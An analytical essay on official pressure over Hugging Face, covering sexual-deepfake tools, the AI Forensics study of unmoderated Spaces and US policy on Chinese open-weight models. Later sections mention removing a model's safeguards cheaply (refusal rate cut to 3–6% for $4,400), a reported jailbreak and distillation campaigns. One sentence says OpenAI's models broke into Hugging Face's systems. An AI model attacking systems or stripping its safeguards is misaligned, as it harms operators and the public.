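Civitai acted mainly because of payment companies, but two public officials have pressed Hugging Face directly over sexual deepfakes. In 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, raised concerns about models that could make sexual images of children, and Hugging Face changed its rules for uploaders. She could seek a fine of up to A$49.5 million. In July 2026 Maggie Hassan, a US senator from New Hampshire, sent the company questions about browser tools that undress women in photographs, but she couldn't make it reply.

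### The Australian standard

Australia's Online Safety Act provides for binding codes and standards on the worst illegal material online, which covers material that the national classification system has refused to classify or probably would refuse to classify. The most serious category is child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material and depictions of extreme crime and violence. According to eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), a set of notes for a parliamentary hearing, the standards took effect in December 2024 and a grace period for enforcement ended in June 2025.

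That month eSafety set up an enforcement taskforce whose priorities included AI models that can create child sexual exploitation material, and "gatekeepers" such as app stores. When eSafety announced the change at Hugging Face, it called model hubs gatekeepers too. It said Australians had downloaded models from hubs like Hugging Face and used them to make sexual images of children, including real children and survivors of abuse.

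App stores can have duties over apps that other people make. In August 2025 eSafety formally warned the Portuguese owner of OmeTV, a random video chat app, for failing to stop adults contacting children. Inman Grant then told Apple and Google that the app had breached Australian law and that their own code required them to act. Both companies removed it. US Attorney General Bondi also wanted Apple to remove an app that autumn, but Inman Grant, unlike Bondi, could cite a published finding against the app and a specific duty on the stores.

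A hub's duty under the Australian rules is fairly modest. Its terms must oblige uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse, and it must enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, whether from a user's report or its own checks. If Hugging Face failed to act, eSafety could seek a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. That is roughly a third of Hugging Face's annual revenue, which was running at about $100 million by June 2026, according to Transformer. eSafety can't ban a service itself, but it can ask the Federal Court to make one unavailable in Australia, only if the service has broken rules of this kind twice and poses a significant risk to the community.

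eSafety used none of these powers against Hugging Face. By January 2026 it had issued two formal warnings under the standards, to OmeTV's owner and to a British provider of "nudify" sites, which produce fake nude images from ordinary photographs. eSafety said it had also warned Hugging Face that Australians were misusing some of the models it hosts to make child sexual exploitation material. That was not one of the two formal warnings, and eSafety otherwise described its dealings with the company as "engagement" about "compliance concerns". This was informal pressure with a binding rule behind it. In *Bantam Books*, the US Supreme Court left room for officials to talk privately to a distributor in order to help it obey a valid law, and eSafety's approach fits that exception better than anything Lieberman or Bondi did.

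Much of eSafety's other work also relies on requests. It can alert a website to an intimate image posted without consent, but the alert does not legally require the website to remove the image. In one recent reporting period eSafety sent 567 of these alerts, and about three-quarters led to removal. It issued few formal removal notices because it seldom needed them. Most failures involved pornography sites, especially those built around hacked and leaked images, which often list no contact and hide where their servers are. A company like Hugging Face, which has a legal department and an office in Brooklyn, is much easier to persuade.

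A formal notice, however, gives the recipient a decision to appeal. After the activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead in September 2025, Australia's Classification Board refused to classify footage of the killing, and eSafety ordered Meta and X to remove it. X asked for a review, the review board decided that adults could watch the footage, and eSafety had to revoke its notices. Someone whose model Hugging Face removes under its new terms has no Australian decision to challenge.

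### What the new terms changed

Hugging Face's content policy now requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" against misuse of their files for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Its 2022 terms already banned unlawful content but did not make uploaders responsible in this way for what others might do with a lawful file. The policy doesn't define "appropriate steps", so a developer might remove pictures of children from the training data, or require users to request access to the model, without knowing whether either would be enough.

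eSafety says the clause binds all account holders, while ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* labels it a rule for Australian users. eSafety is probably right, because it dealt with the company directly and the sentence ConductAtlas quotes simply addresses "you". The policy is dated April 10, 2025, two months before eSafety formed its taskforce and well before it announced the change. Hugging Face may have added the clause later without updating the date.

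A worldwide rule makes commercial sense for a hub. The British nudify provider withdrew from Australia, where its sites had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month. Hugging Face could also have blocked Australians, but it would have lost legitimate users over a small part of its catalogue. A rule for Australian uploaders alone would have missed most of the problem, because Australians can download models uploaded from other countries.

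There is little sign that the clause has changed what Hugging Face hosts. In June 2026 Transformer found more than a dozen adapters from a single user for making fake nudes of prominent people in or around American politics. None had an age check, and their filenames showed they were meant for an image model used mainly for pornography. Hugging Face had removed some of the files that Transformer reported a year earlier, including one for making sexual images of a teenage-looking actress. But Transformer had sent the company a list, which explains those removals at least as well as the new terms do.

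The Australian standards also have a large gap, because they cover the generation of child sexual exploitation material but, as eSafety acknowledges, can't be used against systemic abuse of adults' images. So Hugging Face could comply with the standards while hosting all the adapters of adult politicians, although its own policy on consent forbids them. eSafety can still use other powers to seek the removal of a particular image of an adult.

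### Why the First Amendment does not restrain eSafety

The First Amendment restrains only American governments. It does not bind Inman Grant, an Australian official applying an Australian statute, even if her request changes the rules for Hugging Face's American users. Nor does it bind Hugging Face, which is a private company. An uploader in Texas who lost a model because of the clause would have no First Amendment claim against anyone, even with clear evidence that eSafety caused the removal.

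Hugging Face has more protection than its uploaders, but mainly against enforcement inside the United States. American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' penalties, so eSafety might struggle to recover a fine from the company's American bank accounts. The more realistic threats are to the company's business in Australia and its reputation with other regulators. Those threats are enough to make adding a short clause to a content policy seem a small concession.

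The clause on child sexual exploitation material restricts very little speech that is lawful in the United States, which also treats most such material as criminal. The clause also covers pro-terror material, but American law protects advocacy of violence unless the speaker is inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A language model trained to imitate extremist sermons, perhaps to help moderators recognise them, could therefore be lawful to publish in the United States and still breach the clause. An American official who threatened Hugging Face over that model might face a lawsuit. Hugging Face can, however, remove the model under terms that an Australian official asked for, and no court will consider whether that request was a threat.

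An American official might take advantage of this by quietly asking a foreign regulator to raise a model with the hub. The First Amendment would still apply to the official's part, but a plaintiff would have to trace the removal through two governments and a company. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not do so with only one government involved. Nothing suggests that an American official did this with eSafety.

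### The AI Forensics study

The American episode began with research on Spaces, the tools that run in a browser. On July 28, 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study of what these tools would do and what people asked them to do. The study describes three tests.

The researchers first looked for safeguards. On June 25 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They had a language model search the source code of those that produced images or video for moderation, meaning code that blocks a harmful request or checks the result. Only 3% of the Spaces checked their output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. The sample was nearly 500 Spaces, according to Hassan's letter, so the researchers found moderation in about 15.

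This test covers only the safeguards that each Space's author had added. A model can also refuse a harmful request, or an outside service that runs the model can filter it, and neither safeguard has to appear in the Space's code. The researchers also warn that the language model may have misread some programs.

The researchers therefore tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a six-word request to make her topless. Seven of the nine models did so. Nine is a small sample, but these were the tools that Hugging Face would show a user first, and the researchers did not disguise the request. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind.

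Finally, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces returned an error message to everyone and never produced an image. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Another AI model sorted the submissions by type, and the researchers checked a subset of its work by hand. They collected no names, accounts or internet addresses.

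| Request | Share reported | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual in nature | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the user's picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The person in the picture was a woman | 95% of those requests | 622 |
| Involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all submissions | 39 |

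The most striking result is the low share of public figures. Civitai's banned models mostly imitated public figures, because making one required collecting pictures of the person and training an adapter. An image editor needs only one photograph, so a user can target a colleague or neighbour without training an adapter. The low share also means that a hub can't find most of this abuse by searching for famous names.

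Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. It may well be a lower bound for Spaces that are advertised that way, but it is less convincing as an estimate for ordinary image editors, because people whom Gemini and ChatGPT have turned away are more likely than others to try an unknown tool. Every request failed, so a user may also have reworded the same one several times, and each attempt would have counted as a separate submission. The researchers deliberately kept no account data, so they can't say how many people were involved. They also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, if their software classified the requests correctly, the problem is serious, because users submitted about fifty requests for sexual images of minors in one week to Spaces that nobody had promoted.

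France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, quickly referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. All three can investigate or pass a case on.

The European Parliament had already approved a ban on AI "nudifiers" on June 16, due to take effect on December 2, 2026, subject to final approval by the member states. Stan argues that a ban on apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face, but this ban may reach some of them. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as covering systems designed to make such images and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against them. An unmoderated Space could fit that description, though a downloadable weights file fits it less easily because it does nothing until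 someone runs it.

### Senator Hassan's letter

Hassan, the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on July 30, two days after the study and an accompanying *WIRED* article came out. The committee made the letter public the same day in *Senator Hassan Presses AI Model Platform on Need to Combat Nonconsensual Deepfakes*.

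The letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), contains five numbered questions, several of them with parts:

- What did Hugging Face do, before the reports, to review Spaces, enforce its policies and prevent sexual images of adults and minors?
- What has it done since, and how many Spaces or other tools has it found that can make such images, and removed?
- Has it tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, and what prevented it?
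- How do Spaces work, and who is responsible for preventing misuse: Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer or another supplier?
- How can someone tell Hugging Face that a tool on its site was used to make an intimate image of them?

Hassan set a deadline of August 20. She mentioned no subpoena, hearing, bill or penalty, and did not ask Hugging Face to remove anything. A single senator can't compel a company to answer a letter. A subpoena could, but a minority member can't normally issue one alone.

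Some of the questions still put pressure on the company to remove tools, because an executive who has to report how many it has taken down will not want to report none. Hassan also wrote of "apparent serious flaws" in its moderation. But criticism alone does not meet the *NRA v. Vullo* test for coercion. Hassan regulates neither the company nor anyone it depends on, and a deadline without consequences is closer to persuasion than to coercion. She also sent copies to the committee's Republican leaders, including Eric Schmitt, who had filed the lawsuit that became *Murthy*.

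Hugging Face does not appear to have published a reply, and Hassan does not appear to have announced any further step. Public knowledge of the company's position comes mainly from its remarks to *WIRED*, which Hassan repeated in her letter. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

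| | eSafety, 2025 | Hassan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Models that can make sexual images of children | Spaces that make sexual images of women and children |
| What the official sought | Compliance with a binding standard | Answers to written questions |
| Consequence of refusing | Possible penalty of up to A$49.5 million | None stated |
| What the public could see | An announcement after the terms had changed | The whole letter, on the day Hassan sent it |
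| Known result | A new duty for uploaders | None |

Because Hassan's letter is public, anyone can read it and judge whether she went too far. That makes her easier to hold to account than eSafety, since outsiders have only the regulator's own summary of its conversations with Hugging Face. But even with a dated letter from a senator, a developer whose Space disappeared in August 2026 would have no good way to show that the letter caused the removal. Hugging Face could truthfully cite its own ban on nonconsensual sexual content, the researchers' findings, the French referral and the coming European ban.

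### What the Take It Down Act covers

Hassan was asking about tools that American law mostly does not regulate. The Take It Down Act, which Civitai cited when it banned models of real people, applies to images. It forbids publishing intimate images of people without their consent, or threatening to do so in order to intimidate or extort. AI-made images count if a reasonable person could not tell them from real ones.

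The Act's duties on platforms became enforceable on May 19, 2026. They apply mainly to public websites and apps that exist to carry users' content. A victim, or someone acting for the victim, can send a signed written notice that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice. A platform is not liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, so a cautious platform will remove most of what people report.

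Some large platforms are less cautious than that. Applied Social Media Lab's *Mapping the Burden* (2026), a study of how victims report intimate images, found that dominant platforms tend to leave a reported image up while they check the report, and that most give users little information about what they remove. Hassan's question about how victims can reach Hugging Face concerns the same problem.

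Hugging Face probably counts as a covered platform because users provide most of its content, although no court appears to have considered the question. If so, it would have to act on an intimate image in a dataset or among the sample pictures on a model's page. It would not have to remove the model, because a weights file is not a visual depiction of anybody, even if its only purpose is to produce one. A victim could therefore get every sample picture taken down while the adapter that generated them remained available for download.

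The Act has a similar gap for Spaces. When a Space sends a fake nude only to the user who requested it, that may not count as publication, and the user commits the federal offence only by publishing the picture or making a prohibited threat. Other laws may still apply, particularly if the picture shows a child. But the Act gives the victim no right to have the Space shut down, and the victim may not learn of the picture until somebody shares it. In her informal letter, Hassan therefore asked about a stage of the process that the Act does not regulate.

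### Removing a tool and removing weights

A hub has more control over a Space than over a file that people download. The user gives the Space a photograph and an instruction, and the Space's code passes them to a model and returns the result. As a safeguard, the code could reject the instruction, examine the photograph, or check the new picture before releasing it. The few moderated Spaces that Bouchaud and Semenzin found typically used a ready-made checker that came with Stable Diffusion, an early open-weight image generator. If the checker flags a picture as sexually explicit, the Space returns an error instead.

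None of these checks applies to someone who downloads the weights, so Hugging Face's main options for a weights file are to gate it or remove it. The tests described above suggest that removing a general image editor would also affect people who use it for ordinary jobs. Seven of nine leading models could undress a woman in an image, but more than a quarter of the requests that reached the researchers' Spaces were for tasks such as restoring a picture or removing its background, which an output check would still allow.

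The balance is different for an adapter whose filename pairs a politician with a pornographic image model. It has almost no innocent use, and a check in somebody else's Space won't affect a person who runs it at home. Removing specialised weights may also matter more for video. Kamachee and colleagues found that a few open-weight models, including the Wan 2.x family, account for a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online, and that a few sites, including Civitai, distribute most of their variants. If those sites all removed the variants, casual users would have trouble finding replacements, though existing copies would survive.

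Hugging Face's claim that it can't filter every prompt and output is plausible. It hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, each a program that somebody else wrote, and a filter would have to work with all of them. But it doesn't need to read every prompt to find the riskiest tools. On August 5, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce these images. The researchers ran it on Hugging Face, and it automatically identified Spaces that could.

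The prototype makes the tools easier to find, but Hugging Face must still decide what to do with them. Deleting every Space that fails would remove many popular image editors along with the nudifiers. A better first step would be to require an output check on every image-editing Space and take down those whose developers refuse to add one. This would be stricter than the vague "appropriate steps" in the current policy, but much less strict than a ban on the underlying models.

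Some users would get round the check. Anyone can read a public Space's code, so a competent programmer could copy it, delete the check and run the model on a rented computer. But the people who sent requests to the researchers' Spaces had chosen a free tool that needed no installation, and many would probably not go to that trouble.

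## The US government and Chinese open-weight models, 2025 to 2026

Chinese language models have many more public defenders than the tools Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face about, because so many American companies use them. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. In 2025 and 2026, US officials considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models and adopted a few. There is no public sign that any official asked a hub to take one of these models down.

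### Four measures dropped in 2025

According to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the Trump administration considered four measures in 2025:

- adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations with which trade in controlled goods and technology needs a licence
- publishing an advisory on the threats from Chinese AI developers, prepared by the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director
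- issuing an executive order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach
- using the Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open-source models, for which the department circulated draft rules that summer

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios's questions.

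The executive order would have affected hubs most directly. Nobody can guarantee that a model with billions of weights is secure, so a hub would have had to accept an open-ended risk or drop the models, and most companies would have dropped them. But the order's legal basis would have been doubtful, because an executive order can't override a statute like Section 230, which shields websites from many claims over other people's files.

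Some still support making hosts liable. An article in War on the Rocks calls it "untenable" that nobody bears responsibility for harm from hosting open-weight models, but concedes that if hosts were liable, the most sophisticated attackers would move to hosts beyond the reach of American regulators.

### Kimi K3 and the accusation of theft

Officials returned to these ideas in July 2026. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion weights. It scored close to the best American models and cost much less to use. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights on July 27.

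In the eleven days between, senior officials accused Moonshot of stealing American technology through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had built an internal platform to do this on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that if Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Kratsios also praised ordinary distillation and open models, so the administration's stated complaint was about how Moonshot had made Kimi K3, not about the publication of weights as such. Moonshot published the model's weights on schedule.

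Moonshot denies the accusation, and some American experts doubt that distillation explains much. Anthropic's Fable 5, the model Moonshot allegedly copied, came out only 37 days before Kimi K3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher", according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. In September, three federal agencies nevertheless said that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data to train the model. The experts and the agencies could both be right if Moonshot used the data late in training and it made little difference.

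*Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that a company's intellectual property complaint should go to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block infringing imports, and not be handled with national security powers. This would at least require someone to prove the theft. But it might not work for downloaded files, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's authority covers physical goods and not electronic transmissions.

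The security evidence against Kimi K3 was also fairly weak at first. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies reported that week that it was much less capable at hacking than other leading models. In July, it was easier to show that the model threatened American AI companies' revenue than that it threatened the public.

### The August framework and the September advisory

In August the White House completed a framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release. Developers of closed models can submit them voluntarily. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the document says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released.

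That sentence should give hubs little comfort, because it only limits how people may interpret one voluntary framework. It doesn't stop an agency from using other powers or asking a hub for a favour. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the fight over Chinese models was "still being negotiated separately". Hubs also can't easily check the wording, because the White House did not plan to publish it. When a non-profit sued for records about the review, the government withheld all 60 pages it found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

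On September 8 the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), with a narrower subject than the one officials had shelved in 2025. The agencies warn that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies used proxies and shared accounts, in breach of the American companies' terms and probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

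The agencies recommend three immediate actions, all for American AI companies:

- detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use
- subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less
- share intelligence with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers of model access

None of these steps involves removing a Chinese model from a hub or stopping its use. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* describes the recommendations the same way. People could still cite the advisory as a reason to avoid these models, as two House committees did in November, but the agencies were mainly telling the victims of distillation how to stop it.

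Congress was also working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### The House report and the disclosure plan

The Department of Homeland Security imposed the first formal restriction of the autumn on October 19, when it banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A government can refuse to use a product without restricting anyone else's speech, and the order did not stop private companies from downloading DeepSeek's models or hubs from offering them.

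In November the administration was considering making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they used. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed the idea. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, which carried the Reuters story on November 18, describes it as part of a "name and shame" campaign that would avoid new restrictions. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support. Officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies over the issue.

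A rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models would be a formal measure, but it would work by embarrassing them. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, was already playing down its Chinese models before any such rule applied, telling Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had begun the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They later added the delivery company DoorDash.

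The investigation produced unusually good detail on how much American companies rely on these models:

- Airbnb's customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on one from Moonshot, which the public learned only after an outside developer identified it.
- DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, although it could switch away from most of the others quickly.

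IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, and that the committees accepted that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The committees were more worried about dependence. In the House Homeland Security Committee's foreword, the chairmen recall that rural phone companies bought cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment despite a 2012 warning from Congress, which later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that models are even harder to trace than that equipment, because anyone can download one, adapt it and rename it.

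The report makes twelve recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and bans on using those models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe no recommendation that hubs remove models. The recommendation most likely to affect hubs is a provenance standard, which would record where a model came from. Hubs are an obvious place to display that record, and Hugging Face already lets uploaders name the model they started with. Better labels would help customers of companies like Cursor know what they were using, while leaving Chinese models available to people who wanted them.

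### What trade and emergency powers allow

Behind these warnings are several formal powers. They are weaker against published weights than officials' statements suggest.

| Power | What the government can do | Main obstacle for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence to supply controlled goods, software or technology to a listed organisation | Downloading a model supplies nothing to its developer |
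| Export rules | Control technology that leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals | The rules exclude published technology |
| Supply-chain rules | Ban dealings in a foreign adversary's technology, including its use | They rest on the emergency powers law and share its exemption |
| Emergency economic powers | Block foreign property and forbid transactions | An exemption for informational materials |

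The Entity List restricts what people may send to a company, so Axios probably overstated the effect of a designation when it reported that Americans without a licence would effectively lose access to the developer's models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* calls the list's proposed use against Chinese models a "puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports". Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025. Its GLM models were still on Hugging Face in October 2026, even after the platform took down one altered version of GLM-5.3.

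A designation could still make hosts nervous. If Moonshot were listed, an American company would probably need a licence to give Moonshot's engineers unpublished technical help, and the company's lawyers might advise it to end all contact. GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code because of similar uncertainty. But a hub that only offered a public file for download would have a good argument that the listing did not require it to stop.

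The broader export rules have a similar gap, because they do not cover technology or software that its owner has released to the public without restricting its further spread. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but left out published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. A hub that gated a model in response to official concern might weaken its legal position, because a file that only approved users can get may no longer count as published. The hub would then have to consider whether approving a foreign user amounted to an export.

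The supply-chain rules fit hosting much better. They come from a 2019 executive order by President Trump and let the Commerce Department ban the purchase, import or use of information technology linked to countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* identifies two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the antivirus software of a single company, Russia's Kaspersky, because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 the department banned a whole category, connected-car technology from Chinese and Russian suppliers. It could follow either precedent and forbid American companies to host a named developer's models, or all Chinese models above some level of risk.

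The Kaspersky precedent is imperfect because an antivirus program has deep access to a user's computer and receives regular updates from its maker, while Kimi K3's weights don't change after download, and someone who runs them offline sends no data to Moonshot. The government would have to show that the weights themselves create an unacceptable risk. Such a ban would at least come with published reasons and could be challenged in court.

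The 2019 order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president forbid many foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Congress later exempted information and informational materials in any format, so the president may not use the Act to regulate or prohibit their import or export, "directly or indirectly". The law lists publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs as examples.

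In 2020 the first Trump administration used the Act to order app stores and hosting companies to stop supporting TikTok. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because this exemption covered TikTok's videos as informational materials and the ban would have indirectly stopped people from exchanging them. The law the Supreme Court upheld in 2025 avoided this problem because Congress had passed it specifically for apps like TikTok.

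No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights. The statute's mention of CD-ROMs helps people who want to download the weights, since it shows Congress did not limit the exemption to things a person can read directly. They could also point to the right to receive foreign publications. The government could reply that a model is a machine for producing text, more like Kaspersky's software than a film. The Treasury has long read the exemption narrowly. Its rules exclude works that do not yet exist when the parties make the deal, and exports of software covered by export controls.

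Under that reading, a free hub might have better protection than a large cloud company. Kimi K3 is a finished work that anyone can download. But under its licence, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. A continuing agreement, perhaps with payments and technical support, looks much more like an ordinary transaction that the president can forbid.

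The Treasury could also put Moonshot on its sanctions list, as Bessent suggested. The exemption would still apply in law, but a hub would have to rely on its own reading of it and risk a penalty if that reading was wrong. The Treasury could reduce that risk by stating, on the day of the listing, whether people may host copies of existing weights. When it listed Tornado Cash, it took five weeks to issue similar guidance about the code.

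### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The government had much less difficulty with closed models. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5, which had been released three days earlier, and its sister model Mythos 5. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government relied on export controls and was concerned about a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

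Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. By the next morning, the press was reporting on what appeared to be the first commercial AI product that the US government had forced offline.

The speed was possible because Anthropic had kept the weights on computers it controlled, so it could withdraw access from everyone and restore it later. A similar order to Moonshot would have no legal force in China. An order to Hugging Face on July 28 could have stopped new downloads there but could not have recalled the copies people had made the day before. The export rules also gave the government a stronger case against Anthropic than they would against a hub, because Anthropic had never published the weights.

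The directive had serious drawbacks as policy. Anthropic complied but called the action disproportionate, and warned that the same standard would halt every leading developer's new models. The directive also alarmed allies. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, reports that the European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called the directive "another wake-up call", and argues that it undermined the administration's own plan to spread American AI around the world. Foreign companies that had lost a service overnight had a new reason to prefer weights they could keep, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

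The government gave Anthropic a formal order, so Anthropic knew which authority the government was relying on and could tell the public within hours. If an official instead phoned a hub and got a model removed, the model's uploaders would learn much less.

### Whether warnings should take the place of a ban

By July the administration seemed to favour discouraging companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it. One source told Axios that the approach was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and mentioned procurement rules, Entity List threats and public campaigns against companies that use the models. Another described a plan to highlight possible backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to take control) and encourage American alternatives.

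Ball had predicted that warnings would substitute for a ban. He said he was forecasting this, not proposing it. The entrepreneur Will Manidis objected to it. Someone can think a policy likely without wanting it, but the question is sensitive because Ball works at OpenAI, which sells closed models that compete with Chinese open ones. OpenAI would gain from official warnings about the Chinese models whether or not anyone there had asked for any.

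Unlike a ban, a warning lets a hospital and a game studio reach different conclusions about the same model. The government can also correct a warning more easily if new tests contradict it. But an agency can issue a warning without proving much, which is a serious weakness. A company that receives a vague warning may drop a useful model to avoid trouble, and the model's maker may have no decision to appeal.

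The security case for acting is fairly strong. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official, cites five reports on Chinese models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. One DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Both problems remain when the models run on American servers.

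The evidence of danger also grew after Kimi K3's modest results in July. By September the government considered Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. According to the House report, someone could cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to 3–6% for about $4,400. The chairmen also cite reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn used a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

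Even so, the former official thinks a rush to ban the models would fail, because nobody can recall downloaded weights and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary. The official wants the government to test the models promptly, publish the results, set standards and then restrict the models that fail. The Commerce Department tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025 but did not publish the results for months. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would go further and require every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, to pass safety tests before entering the US market.

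David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, suspects that security is partly a pretext. He wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios's source close to the administration gave this some support, saying that leading AI companies or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models every three to five months. But OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any such conversation, and OpenAI later joined 179 AI companies in signing a letter that urged the government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but favours measures against distillation by Chinese companies.

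Nvidia and Hugging Face also have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", and companies that run such models themselves often need Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNBC that China was "clearly dominating" open models. His company would lose a large part of its traffic if Chinese models disappeared.

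Hugging Face's own experience is the best practical argument for keeping the models available. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, commercial models proved no help in analysing the attack. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, which is on the Entity List. Running it on their own computers, they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. Uren concludes that an outright ban on foreign open-weight models makes no sense for the United States.

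This argument supports access for defenders more clearly than unlimited access for everyone. It also weighs against a warning that treats every Chinese model as unsafe for every purpose. A useful advisory would identify the model, describe the test and name the situations in which the flaw matters. A company could then keep a Chinese model away from its source code but use it to summarise support calls.

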